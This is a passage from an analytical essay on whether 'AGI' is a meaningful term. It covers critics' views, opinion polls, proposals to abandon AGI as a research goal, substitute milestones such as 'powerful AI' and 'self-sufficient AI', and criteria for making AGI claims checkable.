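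The Stargate announcement can be read this way. Son did not name the problems AI would solve, so listeners could supply their own. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, has said AGI will solve climate change, and Hassabis has suggested that AI could end all disease within about ten years. Someone who worries about the climate and someone who worries about cancer could therefore support the same data centers. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) similarly treats "artificial intelligence" as a "mobilising political concept." But "AGI" is not empty in Laclau's sense, at least not yet, because it still excludes spam filters and pocket calculators. Schmidt's claim is also specific enough for a climate scientist to ask how a machine would do it.

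### A myth or a conspiracy theory?

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that the promise of AGI is a cover for abandoning the social contract. If a machine will soon provide for everyone, governments have an excuse to neglect public services, and technology companies can take public money without answering for the results. Hanna and Bender point to Altman's proposal for "universal basic compute," which would give everyone a share of an AI's computing time, as a basic income gives everyone cash. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

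Their argument works best when someone offers AGI as a reason not to act. According to Hanna and Bender, Schmidt said that we should not worry about AI's own carbon emissions, because AGI would deal with climate change. If AGI comes late or not at all, the emissions will remain. But Hanna and Bender also cite Governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that technology could solve homelessness in California and Marc Andreessen's prediction that it will crash wages. Both of these are about "AI," so politicians and investors could go on making such promises without the word "AGI."

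Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, though he says that it isn't exactly one and that many of the field's results are real. He sees three similarities: believers think they have seen a truth hidden from others, they hope for salvation, and their idea is flexible enough to survive failed predictions. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in the summer of 2025, for example, believers moved their forecasts later instead of giving up on AGI.

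Heaven's example is weaker than it looks, because a forecaster who moves a date back after a disappointing product is responding to the evidence, as forecasters should. By contrast, Jeremy Cohen of McMaster University, whom Heaven interviewed, once studied a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, including two of the founders, the others kept their belief and decided that the dead must have brought it on themselves. AGI forecasters do change their dates, so it is fairer to ask whether they move them far enough.

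David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Heaven that the comparison with faith was "completely backwards" because skeptics were the ones denying the obvious. Each side could keep explaining the other's psychology like this indefinitely, but they would learn more by agreeing on a test and a date.

### Salvation and the end of the world

The religious comparison has some basis in how people at AI companies talk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, reportedly led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!", and Brockman has called AGI a "spiritual concept." Shannon Vallor thinks that AGI gives people hope when other ways of improving human life seem exhausted, and that the idea of giving birth to "machine gods" flatters their builders. Kelly Joyce, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, offers the more ordinary explanation that the technology industry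 has always promised too much and the public keeps believing it.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot finds that warnings about AI repeat an old religious story of final chaos followed by peace. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. This does not follow, because a danger that appears in religious stories can still need a policy response, as floods do when they threaten cities.

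Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places fear of AI in a long series that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. It contrasts such fears with the Christian movements that expected Christ's return, whose members looked forward to a permanent utopia and did not think technology would bring it. The essay rightly accepts that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning. The record of failed apocalypses is bound to look reassuring, because nobody would be left to write about one that had happened.

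### What the public thinks

Company leaders and their critics may not use "AGI" as other people do. Polls offer only limited evidence of how the public uses the term, because pollsters usually explain it before asking about it.

Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, surveyed one group of nearly 500 American adults in 2021 and another in 2023. They asked about a computer system that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Agreement that people could build such a system rose between the two surveys. Respondents agreed less strongly that anyone should build it, and most opposed giving it the same rights as a human.

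For its *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), Morning Consult surveyed 2,203 American adults online from April 3 to 6 and also supplied a definition of AGI. According to its write-up, *AI Users Support a Pause As Singularity Fears Ramp Up*, about three in five were concerned about AGI and about the singularity, and nearly as many would support a pause in advanced AI development. Two in three had never used an AI tool. The write-up defines the singularity as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence, which is closer to superintelligence than to Vinge's idea of an unpredictable future.

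The same confusion appears in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, which reports a YouGov poll of 1,118 American voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute. The question it quotes is about "super intelligence," but the article equates this with AGI. Someone who supports a ban on machines far beyond human ability might not support a ban on machines that only match it.

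Opinions may also have changed since these polls. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) found that 48% of American adults had heard a lot about AI by February 2026, up from 26% in 2022.

Pollsters could better test the placeholder thesis by asking half the respondents about "AGI," without explaining it, and the other half about a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. If 60% of both groups were worried, the label would add little. If 60% of the first group were worried but only 45% of the second, people would be reading something into "AGI" that the description leaves out. Pollsters could then ask the first group what they thought the term meant, and check whether hopeful and fearful people gave different answers.

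### Can such a word still refer to something?

Vallor says that AGI, unlike computers and the Internet, does not exist, though Chen and his colleagues would disagree. But people can name a thing, and attach great hopes and fears to it, before anyone builds it. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel in which they destroy the world's great cities and lead to a world government. His bombs kept exploding for days, unlike real ones, yet by 1945 the term referred to something real. However, "atomic bomb" was easier to apply than "AGI" because people didn't have to choose among definitions to recognize the weapon dropped on Hiroshima as an atomic bomb.

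Financial interest doesn't prove a speaker wrong either, though it is a reason to look for independent evidence. Altman benefits if investors believe in AGI, but his critics have interests too. Hanna and Bender, for example, recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, in their essay. Some warnings come from people who gave something up to make them. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. Their departures are evidence that they are sincere, though they could still be mistaken.

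Prospect argues that even warnings about AI suit the industry, because those who celebrate AI and those who dread it both proclaim its awesome power. Yudkowsky's effect on investors partly supports this. But if we treat both praise and alarm as promotion, we can accept almost nothing an insider says about powerful AI as evidence. No observation could then refute the argument, which is the same fault Heaven finds in belief in AGI.

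The AI Now Institute, quoted by Belsunces Gonçalves, says AGI is "purely a marketing term." The best argument against this claim is the term's history. Legg told MIT Technology Review that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe," and that people at conferences in 2010 rolled their eyes at DeepMind's founders. A term with that reputation is unlikely to have been chosen to impress investors.

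Still, the early researchers had high hopes of their own. Legg says he did not have "an especially clear definition" when he suggested the name and was thinking of a field of study. In 2010 Goertzel published a manifesto in which AGI would let people upload their minds and roam the universe. Researchers held these hopes before large investments in AGI began. Fears about thinking machines are older than the term itself. In a 1951 radio broadcast, Turing predicted that such machines would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control."

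## Should the term be replaced?

Several researchers think we should stop using the term "AGI," which Turing did not need when he warned about thinking machines in 1951. But dropping the term would not stop anyone from trying to build AGI, so some critics want to drop the goal too. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented at a major machine learning conference in 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 coauthors argue that AI research should no longer be organized around building AGI.

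### The case against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

- Researchers who share a word assume that they share a goal.
- Vague goals encourage bad science, because someone who hasn't said what would count as failure can read almost any result as progress.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical, as Legg and Hutter allegedly did with their formula.
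- Money, fashion or luck determines which goals people pursue. Industry once bet heavily on expert systems, while most researchers neglected the neural networks behind today's AI.
- The promise of a system that can do anything lets developers put off deciding what it is for. The paper calls this "generality debt," because the postponed work takes more effort later.
- Most of the people AI will affect have no say in its goals, and neither do experts in other fields or universities that cannot afford the computing.

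Many of these problems also occur without AGI. One of the paper's examples is image recognition software, a form of narrow AI, that mistook Black people for gorillas. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes the problems worse, and they don't measure by how much. One could compare papers that aim at AGI with similar papers that don't, and count how many in each group state what result would prove them wrong.

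"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose them. For example, computing power could go to a wider range of projects instead of mostly to AGI. Ten laboratories with a tenth of the computing power each could not have trained the largest language models, but spreading it more widely would protect the field against a single bad bet, like the one on expert systems.

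One objection to dropping AGI as a goal is that researchers could define it better instead. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a workable version of the goal, and that Google DeepMind's levels arguably avoid some of the traps. But they argue that people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" attract hype however carefully anyone defines them.

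Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that if the field must have a single goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings." Nobody would mistake this phrase for a technical specification, which is an advantage, but it is even vaguer than "AGI." For example, cheap machine translation benefits readers and harms translators, and people could disagree indefinitely about whether it benefits human beings overall. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want democratic deliberation to settle such disputes.

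### Eight substitutes

Toner offers four milestones to people who predict a sudden change. These are the last four rows of the table below. For people who mean only that AI still has far to go, she suggests "superintelligence" or "AI that's far more capable than what we have today."

| Substitute | What it measures | Question it answers | Where it is vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Expert ability, plus speed, number of copies and access to tools | When could AI greatly speed up science? | Which fields are "relevant," and how many are "most" |
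| Transformative AI | Effects on the world | Will AI matter as much as the Industrial Revolution? | How large the change must be, and how much of it AI caused |
| Superintelligence | Ability far beyond people's | How far can AI go? | How far is "far," and in how many domains |
| Automated coder | Programming at an AI company | When could the company do without programmers? | Where programming ends and deciding what to build begins |
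| Fully automated AI research | All the work of improving AI | Could an intelligence explosion start? | Whether people who set goals or approve budgets are part of the research |
| AI as adaptable as people | Ability to learn new work | Could displaced workers find other jobs? | Which people, which work and how much training |
| Self-sufficient AI | Survival without people | Could AI dispense with us? | For how long, and whether the last human workers are replaceable |
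| AI with moral status | Whether AI's own interests count | How should we treat AI? | Which evidence would show it |

"Powerful AI" has the most detailed definition. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects "AGI" as imprecise and burdened with "sci-fi baggage and hype." He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do at a computer, including running laboratory equipment, and it works alone for hours, days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The invented system from earlier would clearly not qualify, because it cannot do projects longer than a day.

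Some of these conditions depend on a model's circumstances, so the same model would not qualify if a company had enough chips for only 10,000 copies. Narayanan and Kapoor object in AI Snake Oil that Amodei mixes capability with power, since a model can order materials or direct experiments only if people let it. A company could therefore make a model stop qualifying as powerful AI by disconnecting it from the Internet. That would be a flaw in a scale for comparing models, but Amodei wanted to mark the start of five to ten years of very rapid progress, which a disconnected model would not bring about.

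A fixed definition also makes forecasts easier to compare. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeated the definition and wrote that such AI could be one or two years away. His earliest date is now later, which would be harder to tell if he had also changed the definition.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use a narrower term than AGI, "automated coder", for AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to this. AI could write 99% of the code at a company that would still slow down without programmers to choose what to build and catch the worst mistakes.

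### Can we recognize transformative AI in time?

"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition avoids arguments about which human abilities matter, but nobody can measure a system's effects on the day of its release. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before the first steam railways, and nobody who saw it then could have known how much steam power would matter.

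A definition based on effects therefore cannot provide timely warning of AGI, but people can still use it to make forecasts. Similarly, a committee of economists in the United States usually announces a recession months after it begins, yet people can usefully predict recessions and check the predictions later.

Some people avoid the delay by calling AI transformative if it *could* have such effects once people adopted it. But then they have to judge from a system's abilities what effects it could have, which is the difficulty they had with "AGI."

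### Will "superintelligence" last longer?

Toner recommends "superintelligence" because today's AI is still far from it, but by her own reasoning about "AGI," the word should become less useful as AI gets closer to it. Business Today's *What is 'super intelligence'?* gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans across virtually all domains." A system might greatly exceed people at mathematics years before it did at running a company, and people would then argue about what "greatly" and "virtually all" mean.

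The word "superintelligence" is already losing its meaning for another reason. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," a term also used in that month's White House accord. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* points out that a government report on the risks of super intelligence could then be about ChatGPT or about a machine smarter than any human. According to Business Today, the administration wanted the new term to modify or supersede the legal definition of AI but had not yet defined it. If the term simply took over the old definition, it would cover software as basic as a spam filter.

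Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk followed, saying "super intelligence" on their next earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI," according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*. A new word doesn't remove the incentive to stretch it. Hanna and Bender complain that definitions of AGI mostly suit the organizations trying to build it, and definitions of a substitute can do the same. Nvidia's Jensen Huang would instead ask whether AI does useful work and is "generating profitable tokens," the units of text that models produce on chips like Nvidia's. TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* objects to the profit test because scams are also profitable.

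### Vivid milestones and dull ones

A milestone can be both precise and vivid enough for a broad audience. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) complains that abstract, "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" make people's eyes glaze over, and adds that people interpret them in very different ways. Under her own milestone, AI is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to run power plants, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do all this.

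Cotra thinks such AI could exist within five years and probably will within ten. She expects many people who say AGI is already here to find this crazy, a disagreement that can go unnoticed when people just say "AGI". Reaching her milestone also depends on how widely companies use AI, since a model that could run a power plant doesn't count toward it if people still run every plant. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate quickly, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her.

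Even this milestone has borderline cases. Cotra expects a period when AI and robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are replaceable. No one could run the full test either. A partial test in which people merely stayed away could mislead, because machines with ten years of spare chips would look self-sufficient for ten years.

Vividness can also reduce credibility. Amodei avoids talk of uploaded minds and space travel because he thinks it makes claims about AI seem unreal. One of Toner's suggested milestones, in which civilization's energy output grows tenfold every year, has this problem. At that rate, output would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth in about four years. The milestone would be obvious to everyone, but it would come far too late to be useful in a law meant to prepare for advanced AI.

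Precision doesn't guarantee relevance either. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) proposes an intermediate stage between narrow AI and AGI, at which a system performs well on diverse tasks without any settings that people must tune, such as how fast it learns. Researchers can count these settings, but an employer or a safety regulator has little reason to care how many there are. The proposal also requires someone to choose the tasks, as does LeCun's "superhuman adaptable intelligence."

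### The case for keeping the word

The term "AGI" is well established. METR notes that several companies have said they intend to build AGI. Anyone who stopped using the term would still have to explain it to readers of those companies' plans. Older forecasts and research also use it, and a new name would make them harder to find and compare.

People also still understand from the word roughly what the companies want to build, which is enough for coordination. Aguilera Briones distinguishes four purposes: coordination, verdicts, forecasts and warnings. A forecast needs something people can track over time, and a warning should come early, even if that means more false alarms. One definition of AGI is unlikely to be best for all four purposes, which is a reason to choose a definition for each but not necessarily to abandon the word.

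Most misunderstandings would disappear if speakers stated their definition. Jasmine Sun complains in *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, that news articles define AGI only with a short phrase like "AI better than humans at cognitive tasks." Even from that phrase, readers can tell that the writer doesn't mean robots or consciousness, though not which humans the AI must outperform or at how many tasks.

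But even if a company defines AGI carefully in a report, most people will see only a headline saying that it has built AGI. The case for keeping the term is therefore much stronger when people use it to describe what they hope to build than when they use it to announce that they have built it.

### What would make an AGI claim checkable?

Aguilera Briones proposes settling the definition before arguing about whether a machine meets it. He grades definitions as low, partial or high on five questions:

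1. Would competent people agree on the result of the test?
2. Does the definition require breadth, with the areas fixed in advance or tasks the system was not prepared for?
3. Does it state whether the system must set its own goals?
4. Does it identify the people or standard for comparison?
5. Will the rule mean the same thing later?

OpenAI's Charter gets "partial" on all five. The measures by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Chollet do best, with "high" on the test, breadth and comparison and "partial" on the other two. Aguilera Briones separately records who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can appeal and who may change the rules.

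Aguilera Briones's method can identify a bad definition, but it cannot settle the choice between two good ones. Hendrycks's and Chollet's definitions get identical grades but measure different things, so people would still have to agree on which to use. That will be hard if one side gains from the choice. The delay could also be dangerous if safety measures had to wait for agreement. Aguilera Briones avoids this by limiting his proposal to decisions that depend on the label, and he notes that research on how AI systems behave can continue without it.

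He concludes that nobody can publicly check a claim of AGI until the speaker specifies the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and the rule for certifying success. Earlier cases suggest some additions. Astra's two scores came from different test harnesses, and the invented system passed or failed depending on how we weighted its tasks. A speaker should therefore specify:

- the exact version of the system, its tools and how much human help it gets
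- the definition of AGI, including whether it covers physical work and autonomy
- the people the system must match, such as average adults or experts
- the tasks, who chooses them and how much each counts
- the passing score, and whether one very low score means failure
- who runs the test, by what date, and who can challenge the result

Suppose a company defines AGI as the ability to do most paid computer work as well as a typical professional. It predicts that by the end of 2027 its model, with a web browser and no human help, will do at least 400 of 500 tasks that well. An outside group will choose the tasks at random, weighted by the wages people earn for such work. Expert reviewers will grade the results without knowing which ones the model produced. Failure in one occupation will not disqualify the model, and a second group will hear any appeal.

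People who reject the company's definition could still agree on whether the prediction came true. A weaker model is more likely to pass by luck when there are fewer tasks. A model that succeeds at 78% of all such work would reach the 80% mark about 15% of the time with 500 tasks, and more than a third of the time with 100.
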